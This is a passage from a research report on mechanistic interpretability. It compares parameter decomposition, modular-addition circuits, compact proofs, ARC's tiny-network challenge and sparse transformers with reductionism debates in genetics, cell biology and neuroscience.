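Their method, *targeted* parameter decomposition, needs less computation because it splits only the parts of the weights that a chosen set of inputs uses. The rest goes into the delta component, which stays fully switched on for other text. They used the method to extract the parts of the four-layer model that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, compared with 2 or more on every other language tested.

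The delta component is small in the full method, but now it holds most of the network and can also hold parts of the behaviour under study. If two mechanisms do the same job, the decomposition can keep one and leave the other in the delta component. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model they trained to copy a number in two separate attention layers, where the decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Removing the listed parts might therefore fail to erase a skill from the model.

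For much larger models, the results most critical of VPD come from a group with a competing method. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained VPD on a single weight matrix in each of three models. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model five texts, four on which a component was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also removed components to change one feature, and measured how well the effect was limited to that feature, compared with removing random components.

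| Model | Odd one out: VPD | Odd one out: Cao's method | Edit compared with random: VPD | Edit compared with random: Cao's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 times | 3.1 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 times | 2.7 times |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 times | 6.7 times |

On the two larger models, VPD's components scored close to chance on interpretability. Cao and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than VPD, and decomposing one matrix is a different task from decomposing a whole network. Still, ignoring low causal importances had greatly improved VPD's scores in the four-layer model, and here it left them near chance. So far, the encouraging results on whole networks come from very small models.

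The competing method scores better partly because it gives up what made decomposing weights attractive. It ties each component to a feature of the activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output, but it doesn't require them to add up to the matrix or require unneeded ones to be removable. So it has a reconstruction error again, like an SAE. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula, so the distinction between splitting weights and splitting activations is less sharp than it first appears.

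### Where the residue has moved

In VPD, very little of the unexplained residue is in the delta component. Some is in the combined effect of the subcomponents labelled unneeded, and some is in the many needed subcomponents that nobody has interpreted, such as most of the 150 behind "her". Two further gaps don't show up in any of the loss figures.

To identify which 205 parts matter at a token, VPD needs a separate network that predicts causal importance from all the model's activations over the whole text. This network's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. We may therefore learn what a subcomponent does when it is needed and still have no short description of when it is needed. For attention, the pairs of subcomponents provide part of that description. For example, a query subcomponent that matches "it" matters only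 when there is an "it" to match.

The decomposition also leaves the interactions between subcomponents unexplained. Their effects don't necessarily add up, even though their weights do, because a neuron applies a nonlinear function to the total. Suppose one subcomponent sends 2 to a neuron and another sends −1, and the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero. Together they produce an output of 1, but separately they would produce 2 and 0, so their interaction coefficient is 1 − (2 + 0) = −1. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs reduce each such relationship to a single number that holds for one prompt. As they point out, nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone.

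They made a preliminary check of the MLPs and found signs that these interactions are simpler than the worst case, though they call the evidence far from definitive. They suspect that training is the reason, since it would be hard to remove parts in any combination if many of them interacted strongly. But the adversary's success after 160 steps shows that some combinations still matter a great deal. The divergence figures alone don't show what causes this damage. It may be mostly noise that no longer cancels, in which case the effects of the parts could still be nearly additive, and a short description would lose little by ignoring the noise. Or it may come from strong interactions among parts that look unimportant individually, in which case VPD has missed some of the structure it was designed to find.

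## Can any trained network be explained completely?

Researchers can run very small networks on every possible input and inspect every weight, which should make it easier to tell noise from structure that a decomposition missed. If reduction works for any networks, it should work for these or for networks trained to be simple.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is *modular addition*, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number P. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for P = 113. The network memorised these pairs first and abruptly started to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call *grokking*.

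The team said that it had fully reverse-engineered the result. The network places each number on several circles, much as the helix in larger language models does. For a circle with frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers combine the positions of a and b into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and the output matrix then scores each candidate answer c using the identity

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

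The network adds up these scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, 100 + 20 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 113. For c = 7, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines are 1 and their sum is 5. For c = 8, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998.

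Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When they replaced the scores with this sum, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% was, on balance, noise that made the predictions slightly worse.

The fit was looser inside the MLP. A quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, and less for the other 79. When the researchers kept only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons' activations, the loss fell by 77%, so the rest of what the neurons compute doesn't help with the task.

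### One task, several algorithms

A network with a slightly different design can solve the same problem differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights never change, so that it can't use attention to multiply. The ordinary transformer added angles, as above (the "clock" algorithm). The other averaged the two points and used the direction of the midpoint (the "pizza" algorithm).

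On a clock face with 12 numbers, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoint of 6 and 7, because both pairs add up to 1. But the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre itself, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although these pairs have different sums. The pizza score is therefore weak when the numbers are nearly opposite each other:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

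When Zhong and colleagues reduced the second network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had tried only the clock formula could easily have mistaken the unexplained quarter for noise. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle does poorly on different sums. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, or didn't use circles at all.

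Even then, nobody had explained how the MLP does its part. Researchers had confirmed what it outputs by running it on every input, which is a check and not an explanation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that in pizza networks it approximates an integral. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, and the neurons' phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions approximates

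∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve.

This is a small version of the system Hendrycks and Hiscott describe, in which many weak, nonlinear contributions produce something that no single component computes. Yet one line of calculus describes what all the neurons at a given frequency do together. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. They also found that the network uses extra circles, at twice each main frequency, to make up for the pizza algorithm's weak spots. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these circles but thought they had little effect on the predictions.

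So a network that researchers had called fully understood still had undiscovered structure. The same was true of networks that combine other mathematical objects, such as permutations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained these networks by extending the idea of adding angles, but *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that this explanation and a later one both missed much of the networks' internal structure.

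Some of the unexplained remainder may be noise. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) uses an architecture so simple that one can work out ideal weights by hand, but the trained weights still contain "quite a bit of noise" around that solution. An idealised account can also make a network seem more accurate than it is. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on partly wrong answers, which got only 0.40% of sums right. Idealised networks built from the wave patterns in their weights got 95.8% right. The trained networks contained the algorithm in some form, but an account that described only the algorithm would wrongly predict nearly all of their answers.

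### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

People have called these networks "fully understood" at different stages, so a stricter standard would help. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every input always proves its exact accuracy, but takes no understanding. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that still guarantees high accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can use this standard to grade an explanation regardless of how they found it.

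Unlike an ordinary ablation, a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation omits takes the values that would do the most harm.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The table shows the accuracy guaranteed by proofs that use progressively more of this explanation.

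| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the path that bypasses attention | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right when the largest and last numbers appear with any one other number, it is also right when they appear with a mixture of others. This step cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lower it far more, although the network and its true accuracy are the same in every row.

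The researchers attribute much of this loss to *compounding structureless errors*. The attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, but they are computed by multiplying several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

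Suppose that each of 32 numbers has an error of 1, and that a layer adds them with random signs to produce each of 32 new numbers. The new errors are typically about 5.7, but a worst-case bound has to allow for 32. After three such layers, the typical error is about 180 and the bound is about 33,000. Computing the result exactly would show that the errors mostly cancel, but the proof was supposed to avoid that long calculation.

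Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, the residue would contain a fact about the whole network that we could establish only by doing the whole calculation, which is close to the strong form of weak emergence that the pessimistic argument requires. But "random errors mostly cancel" is also a short reason, though it isn't a proof, because the errors in a trained network might not be random.

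### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, wants to make this weaker kind of argument precise. Its researchers look for *mechanistic estimates*, which predict a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of testing it on examples. These estimates may assume that errors cancel unless there is reason to think otherwise. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) tried this on networks that pick the largest of several numbers.

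In 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as a challenge to anyone hoping to understand networks completely. ARC judges an explanation by two standards. The first is that the explanation should yield an estimate of the network's accuracy at least as good as one from testing random inputs using the same amount of computation. The second, *surprise accounting*, is more demanding. It adds up, in bits, everything the explanation assumes and whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy given the explanation. A yes-or-no fact about a weight counts as one bit. The network is fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits training used to select it.

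ARC's main examples are networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and handles lists of two, with about one error in 13,000. Its output is made of flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper, and one can check each piece. The explanation takes 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the slopes on four pieces, and 22 for the nearly perfect match between the slopes on two more. That is plausibly about what training had to supply, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

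ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands a network with 32 parameters that handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, handles lists of ten, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC explained five of those neurons. For example, one tracks the largest number before the latest one, and others track the largest number with one particular position left out. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the small errors in the descriptions add up.

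Random testing is hard to match even for this network. Running the network once takes about 2,900 multiplications, so testing it on 10,000 random inputs takes about 29 million and estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard matching that precision with the same amount of computation as a major research breakthrough.

Several readers have tried. One found that the inputs to four of the neurons closely fit a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Removing almost any neuron badly damages its accuracy. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have turned these findings into the estimate that ARC asked for, or to have published a complete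 account.

Small networks may be hard to explain partly because they are small. ARC's researchers used the same idea of leaving one position out to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons. The trained network has only 16, so it may have to blend steps that a larger one could keep apart. The trained network may also not have learned a clean rule. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes another puzzle network whose mechanism the solvers worked out. It argues that nobody could recover the intended rule from that network because the network had never learned it.

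ARC says that because large language models can easily do these tasks, understanding the tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones. This is true if full understanding means accounting for the exact error rate, as it does for ARC. But an explanation used to check, for example, whether a model is deceiving its users can ignore most of the small errors, so it may not require understanding the tiny networks first.

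### Training a network to be simple

Researchers can also make the network itself easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

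The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average value. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models without the constraint. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

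The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string. This explains both where the head attends and what it copies, which attribution graphs with frozen attention can't do.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A researcher who had tested only short lists would not have expected it. Gao and colleagues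 therefore used a short explanation to identify an edge case, which should be impossible if premise 4 of the pessimistic argument is true.

Even these models are far from completely explained. Interpreting a circuit took about a day, and the team chose three that looked simple. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the components that the simplified account omits have another 1,217. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

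A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models each have a meaning of their own across all the circuits they take part in, unlike weights in the dense models used as controls. The other non-zero weights remain unexplained, and explaining each weight separately does not yet explain what they do together.

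Sparse models are simpler, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Do the lessons carry over to large models?

Sparse models are less efficient than dense ones partly because ordinary hardware multiplies by zeros as if they were any other number, so a model in which one weight in 1,000 is non-zero wastes most of its arithmetic. Gao and colleagues also mention that their training leaves many neurons dead. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain with better hardware and training, and only that remainder could come from untangling the model's computations. One could take it as evidence for the pessimistic reading, on the grounds that dense models are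 more capable because their computations overlap in ways that no small set of parts can capture.

They linked the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on colons at the end of lines of code worked less well, and they call these results preliminary. Each bridge is also, as they point out, a kind of sparse autoencoder, so explaining the dense model this way again leaves a reconstruction error.

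Without a bridge between the two, explaining a sparse model helps us understand a dense one only if both solve the task the same way. The bracket mistake suggests that they sometimes do. But similar performance is weak evidence of a similar mechanism, as the clock and pizza algorithms show. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks that all reached 100% accuracy, and found that the smallest sufficient circuit had two components in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one.

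The favourable cases refute the general claim that trained networks can't be explained through their parts. In a network trained on modular addition, hundreds of neurons contribute to every answer, yet the explanation is short. These cases are weaker evidence about large models, because the researchers chose tasks that a short program can solve, so any general solution the network learns has a good chance of being short too. Nobody knows of a short program for writing a persuasive letter, and there may not be one.

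Failures to explain small networks don't straightforwardly carry over to large models either. The 432-parameter network hasn't been fully explained by a standard that no one has tried to meet for a language model, and it has little room to keep its computations separate. A large model has more room, but it also has far more to represent, and superposition suggests that it runs short of room too. Of these difficulties, the buildup of small errors is the most likely to get worse with size, because a large model has dozens of layers. Whether that matters depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation that ignores the noise can still predict how a model will usually behave, and even some of its mistakes, but it can't guarantee that the noise will never combine to produce something harmful.

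## What do reductionism debates in biology and complex systems show?

Other sciences have had unexplained residues for much longer, and in several cases we know what became of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott appeal to such cases when they compare neural networks with the weather. These comparisons are easy to misuse because "explaining" a system can mean predicting how it varies, listing its parts, or understanding what the parts do, and a science can complete one of these when it has barely started another.

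### Where the missing heritability went

*Heritability* here means the share of a trait's variation in a population that comes from the added-up effects of genetic differences. Family studies put it at about 80% for human height. In the 2000s, geneticists began testing hundreds of thousands of *variants*, places in the genome where people's DNA differs, to find which were associated with a trait. *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* (Manolio, Collins and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the results. Studies of tens of thousands of people had linked at least 40 regions of the genome to height, and together these regions explained about 5% of the variation. For type 2 diabetes, 18 regions explained 6% of the heritability. Geneticists already called the unexplained heritability "dark matter", a name SAE researchers later gave to reconstruction error.

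Manolio and colleagues listed several suspects. There might be many more variants with effects too small to detect, or rare variants that the tests didn't cover. Genes might interact. Or the family estimates might be too high, since relatives share homes as well as DNA, in which case some of the missing heritability had never existed. One study had checked this last possibility for height. Full siblings share half their DNA on average, but in that study the share ranged from 37% to 62%, so the researchers could ask whether siblings who shared more were also closer in height. The answer again implied a heritability of 80%. (The newsletter post *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* points out that such comparisons also pick up some gene interactions.)

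The gap first narrowed substantially without anyone finding a new variant. In *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010) fitted all 294,831 measured variants at once in 3,925 unrelated people. This amounts to testing whether people with slightly more similar DNA are slightly more similar in height. Together, the variants explained 45% of the variation. Earlier studies had missed most of this because they tested variants one at a time and set a very strict threshold to avoid false positives. If 1,000 variants contributed equally to the 45%, each would explain 0.045% and would typically need a sample of about 66,000 people to pass the usual threshold.

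Larger samples then located the variants. By 2014, geneticists had found 697 regions that explained 16% of the variation in height. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022) used data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants, which account for nearly all of the heritability due to common variants.

Estimating the contribution of rare variants required whole-genome sequencing. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues analysed 40 million variants in 347,630 people in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (2026, first published online in November 2025). Averaged over 34 traits, the variants captured about 88% of the heritability that the researchers estimated from relatives in the same database. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. For 15 traits, the estimates from variants and from relatives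 did not differ significantly.

The ratio varied widely around this average, from 34% for the length of telomeres (the caps on chromosomes) to 129% for the level of a liver enzyme. A ratio above 100% must come from an error in one of the estimates. For height, the ratio was 80%. Wainschtein and colleagues suggest several sources for the 12% missing from the average, including extremely rare variants, long DNA rearrangements that their method reads poorly, stretches missing from the reference genome, and interactions that inflate the family estimates. They don't know how much each contributes.

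Most of the residue turned out to consist of small effects that add up. Interactions, the explanation most favorable to opponents of reductionism, were not needed to account for that part.

### Explained variance without a mechanism

The 88% figure covers all the variants together. The individual variants that Wainschtein and colleagues could identify accounted for only 31% of the heritability from common variants and 11% of that from rare ones, or roughly a quarter of the family-based estimate. Identifying a variant also doesn't explain how it affects the trait. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* calls it a key finding of the field that researchers can't readily link most genetic associations to the trait by a mechanism.

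Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) proposed a reason in *An expanded view of complex traits*. They estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height. The median variant was associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimetres, compared with 1.43 millimetres for those that had passed the strict threshold. In schizophrenia, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis, genes with obviously relevant functions contributed only slightly more than their share. The category that contributed most was simply the largest one, genes whose proteins bind to other proteins.

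In the *omnigenic* model, a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. But gene regulatory networks are so interconnected that almost any gene active in the relevant cells slightly affects the core genes, and these peripheral genes are so numerous that together they account for most of the heritability. *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) later formalized the idea. Relatively simple traits can also show this pattern. According to *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, the level of urate in the blood, which has fairly well understood causes, can depend on a huge number of variants.

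If the omnigenic model is right, a complete list of genetic variants and their effects would be true and would predict well, but most variants would have no explanation beyond slightly disturbing something that disturbs something else. The core genes would still have more specific explanations. Nanda and colleagues similarly describe networks as having legible structure with a long tail of messy heuristics.

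Predictions from such a list can also be less accurate in other populations. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* reports that the 12,111 height variants account for 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10% to 20% among people of other ancestries. The likely reason is that many of the listed variants are markers near the causal ones, and the two occur together less reliably in other populations. Predictions based on the causal variants themselves would lose less accuracy.

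Nor does a good additive fit show that the genes themselves act additively. Suppose one copy of an allele A is enough to switch a trait on, so that people with no copy score 0 and people with one or two copies both score 1. A second copy adds nothing, which is as non-additive as a single gene can be. But if A makes up a share p of the copies in the population and q = 1 − p, the share of the variance that a straight line through the number of copies explains is

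2q ÷ (2q + p).

For p = 0.1 this is 95%. Few people then have two copies, so the line hardly ever has to deal with them.

Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, fitted real height data with one model in which one allele always dominates and another in which variants act only through randomly chosen pairs. Each explained a large share of the variation, with estimates even higher than the additive model's. Whichever type of effect is fitted first accounts for most of the variance.

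In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) found that additive effects typically account for over half of the genetic variance, and often for nearly all of it. They also showed why we should expect this even where genes interact. In *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance in Mimulus guttatus*, Monnahan and Kelly (2015) measured 11 pairs of genetic regions that affect the flowers of a monkeyflower. They found abundant interactions, and the average effect of an allele depended strongly on which other alleles the plant carried. They nevertheless concluded that most of the genetic variance was likely to be additive.

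The same warning applies to the networks in this report. Explaining 90% of the variance with a sum of dictionary latents, or 84% with a set of single-word effects, does not show that the network computes by adding.

### How far the comparison with genetics goes

Heritability describes differences between people. If everyone carries the same version of a gene, that gene contributes nothing to heritability, even if nobody could live without it. Interpretability researchers want to know how one particular system works, which is closer to asking how a body grows than why some bodies are taller. Their variance measures have the same limitation as heritability, since a component that is the same on every token adds nothing to the FVU's denominator but may be essential.

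Geneticists could also estimate from family studies how much there was to find, so they could tell that 5% was far too low and that 88% was close. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much of an SAE's error is structure that the model uses and how much is noise. But interpretability researchers can alter any part of a network and run it again to see what happens, which geneticists can't do to people.

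They could also use the 2010 approach of measuring the total before finding the individual contributions. Suppose a researcher switches each part of a network on or off by tossing a coin. She then makes a second pattern, in which each part has an even chance of copying its setting from the first pattern and otherwise gets a new toss. The two patterns resemble each other as relatives do. Over many such pairs, if the parts' effects simply add up, the correlation between the two outputs is 0.5. If the output consists only of interactions between two parts at a time, the correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A correlation of 0.4 would then mean that 60% of the variance is additive and 40% comes from pairs, provided there are no larger interactions. Varying the amount of copying would help to separate those. The total would include the weak interactions that methods like SPEX can't detect individually,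 but it wouldn't show what any of them do.

### A cell with 149 unexplained genes

A list of parts can be complete even when the function of many parts is unknown. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016) describes a bacterium from which Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues had removed nearly every gene it could do without. It had 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow independently in the laboratory. They didn't know what 149 of those genes did, though for some they had a rough guess, such as "moves something across the membrane".

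Their first design, based largely on what biologists already knew about essential genes, had not produced a living cell. Better experiments showed that many genes the team had left out were needed for healthy growth, and that some apparently dispensable genes were backups for each other, so the cell could lose either but not both. Neural network circuits that omit backup attention heads fail in the same way.

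Within three years, the share of unexplained genes had fallen from 31% to about 18%. Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019) studied a slightly larger and sturdier version of the cell in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*. It had 493 genes, of which about 90 still had no clear function. Biologists reduced the share by ordinary means, comparing the genes with known ones and working out which chemical reactions the cell must be carrying out.

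Some genes are hard to explain one at a time. The 473-gene cell divided into bodies of widely varying shapes and sizes. In *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell*, Pelletier, Sun and colleagues (2021) found that adding back seven genes together restored nearly normal division. Only two of the seven were known division genes, and the functions of most of the others were unknown. So biologists know which genes the cell needs for a regular shape, but not yet how those genes produce it. The same is true of most of the 150 subcomponents behind "her" in the four-layer language model.

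In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) combined thousands of reactions into a model of the cell's metabolism, DNA copying and protein production. The simulated cell doubled in about the time a real one takes, even though the model could not include whatever the unexplained genes contribute. Getting an overall quantity like the doubling time right is therefore weak evidence that an account of the parts is complete, especially when many of the model's rates came from measurements of the real cell.

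Biologists can count genes before they know what any of them does, because genes are separate stretches of DNA. A neural network has no agreed list of parts, so it has no equivalent of a figure like "90 out of 493". Interpretability researchers have the advantage in simulation, because a network is already a perfect simulation of itself. Biologists had to build their simulations of the cell, and they learned a good deal about it along the way.

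### Radios, organisms and levels

Biologists were debating reductionism well before they had a minimal cell. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik, who studied cell death, imagined colleagues trying to repair a broken radio by their usual methods. They would buy many identical radios, sort the components by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory would find a wire whose removal stops the music and name it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. Another would find the Most Important Component, and the two would quarrel. This method might find a burnt-out part, but it would be useless for a radio that needed tuning, because every part would be present and look normal and only the settings would be wrong.

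Lazebnik wasn't attacking explanation by parts, although critics of interpretability could easily use his story that way. An engineer who repairs the radio also thinks in terms of parts, but she has a diagram that shows how they connect and gives a number for each. Lazebnik wanted biologists to develop a language as exact as that. Interpretability has nearly the reverse problem. It starts with the exact diagram, but the diagram has billions of numbers and nobody knows how to read it. The parody still applies to research that labels a component by what breaks when it is removed.

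The virologist Marc Van Regenmortel made a broader case in *Reductionism and complexity in molecular biology* (2004), arguing that molecular biologists had expected too much from studying components in isolation. His example was knockout experiments, in which researchers delete a supposedly vital gene from a mouse and often see no effect, or an unexpected one, because other genes compensate. He also blamed reductionism for disappointing progress on vaccines and drugs. The systems biologists who took up such complaints still studied parts, but they measured more of them at once and wrote equations for how they interact. The simulated minimal cell is a product of that work.

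Philosophers have separated two claims that are both called "reductionism". The first is that living things consist only of molecules, which hardly anyone in the debate denied. The second is that the molecular explanation is always the best. Philip Kitcher attacked the second claim in *1953 and All That* (1984). Genes on different chromosomes pass to offspring independently because chromosomes pair up and then separate when the body makes eggs and sperm. Kitcher argued that molecular detail would not improve this explanation, since anything that paired and separated in the same way would give the same result.

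Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this tradition to neural networks. They note that in the life sciences, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, and no single level is the mechanistic one. A neuron's firing, for example, is a simple step in one explanation and the thing to be explained in another. They therefore think interpretability researchers can dismiss Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism, and they doubt that a network has one true decomposition. This answers the charge in principle, but leaves open whether any level of a large language model has few enough parts, with simple enough relations, for people to use.

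Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by finding patterns, taking functions apart and intervening systematically. Their best example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone, which ordinary testing had not predicted. Researchers who looked inside found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. A description at this level makes the edge case easy to understand and similar mistakes easy to foresee.

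### Would the methods work on a machine we understand?

When a method fails to explain a brain, we can't tell whether the method is bad or the brain is too complicated. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed that ambiguity in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, the chip in several home computers and games consoles of the late 1970s and 1980s. Engineers designed the chip, so the results could be compared with a correct explanation of how it works. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors.

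They first disabled each transistor in turn, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain region. Disabling a transistor made no difference to any game in nearly half of cases, and stopped all three from starting in nearly as many. In a small number of cases, it stopped only one game. These last transistors carry out small general operations that only one game happened to need during the test, so a neuroscientist who concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong would be wrong.

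Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning the stimulus it responds to most. Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning in the chip by comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest point on the screen. Some transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, although no transistor's function is to represent it. Other analyses found a few real features, such as the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's operations, but no analysis recovered the design, in which registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit combines them, and a decoder reads instructions.

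This counts against concluding that a system is irreducible because researchers failed to reduce it. The 6502 microprocessor has a description in terms of its parts that fits in a textbook, but competent researchers with perfect data and the ability to repeat any experiment did not find it. Later tests support the same conclusion for neural networks, since several methods did badly on networks with planted circuits and on artificial activations with known features.

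The comparison is limited for two reasons. First, the games were programs in memory, separate from the chip, so a search for game-specific transistors was bound to mislead. A language model has no such division, since its weights hold both the machinery and much of the model's knowledge. Second, interpretability researchers have better tools than single lesions. Interchange interventions on the chip's registers, for example, would give an experimenter a far better chance of working out what the registers hold.

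### From a wiring diagram to a fly's responses

In 2024, researchers completed a *connectome*, a map of every neuron and its connections, for an adult fruit fly's whole brain. This gave neuroscientists something closer to the chip's circuit diagram. The map doesn't record how strongly each connection acts or how each neuron behaves over time, so people had good reason to doubt that it would predict much.

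The fruit fly's wiring diagram has predicted a fair amount. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons using their wiring, a very simple standard model of a neuron, and a guess from each neuron's chemistry about whether it excites or inhibits others. Switching on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons caused activity to spread to neurons that drive feeding. The model also predicted which other neurons would trigger feeding movements, and experiments on live flies confirmed this.

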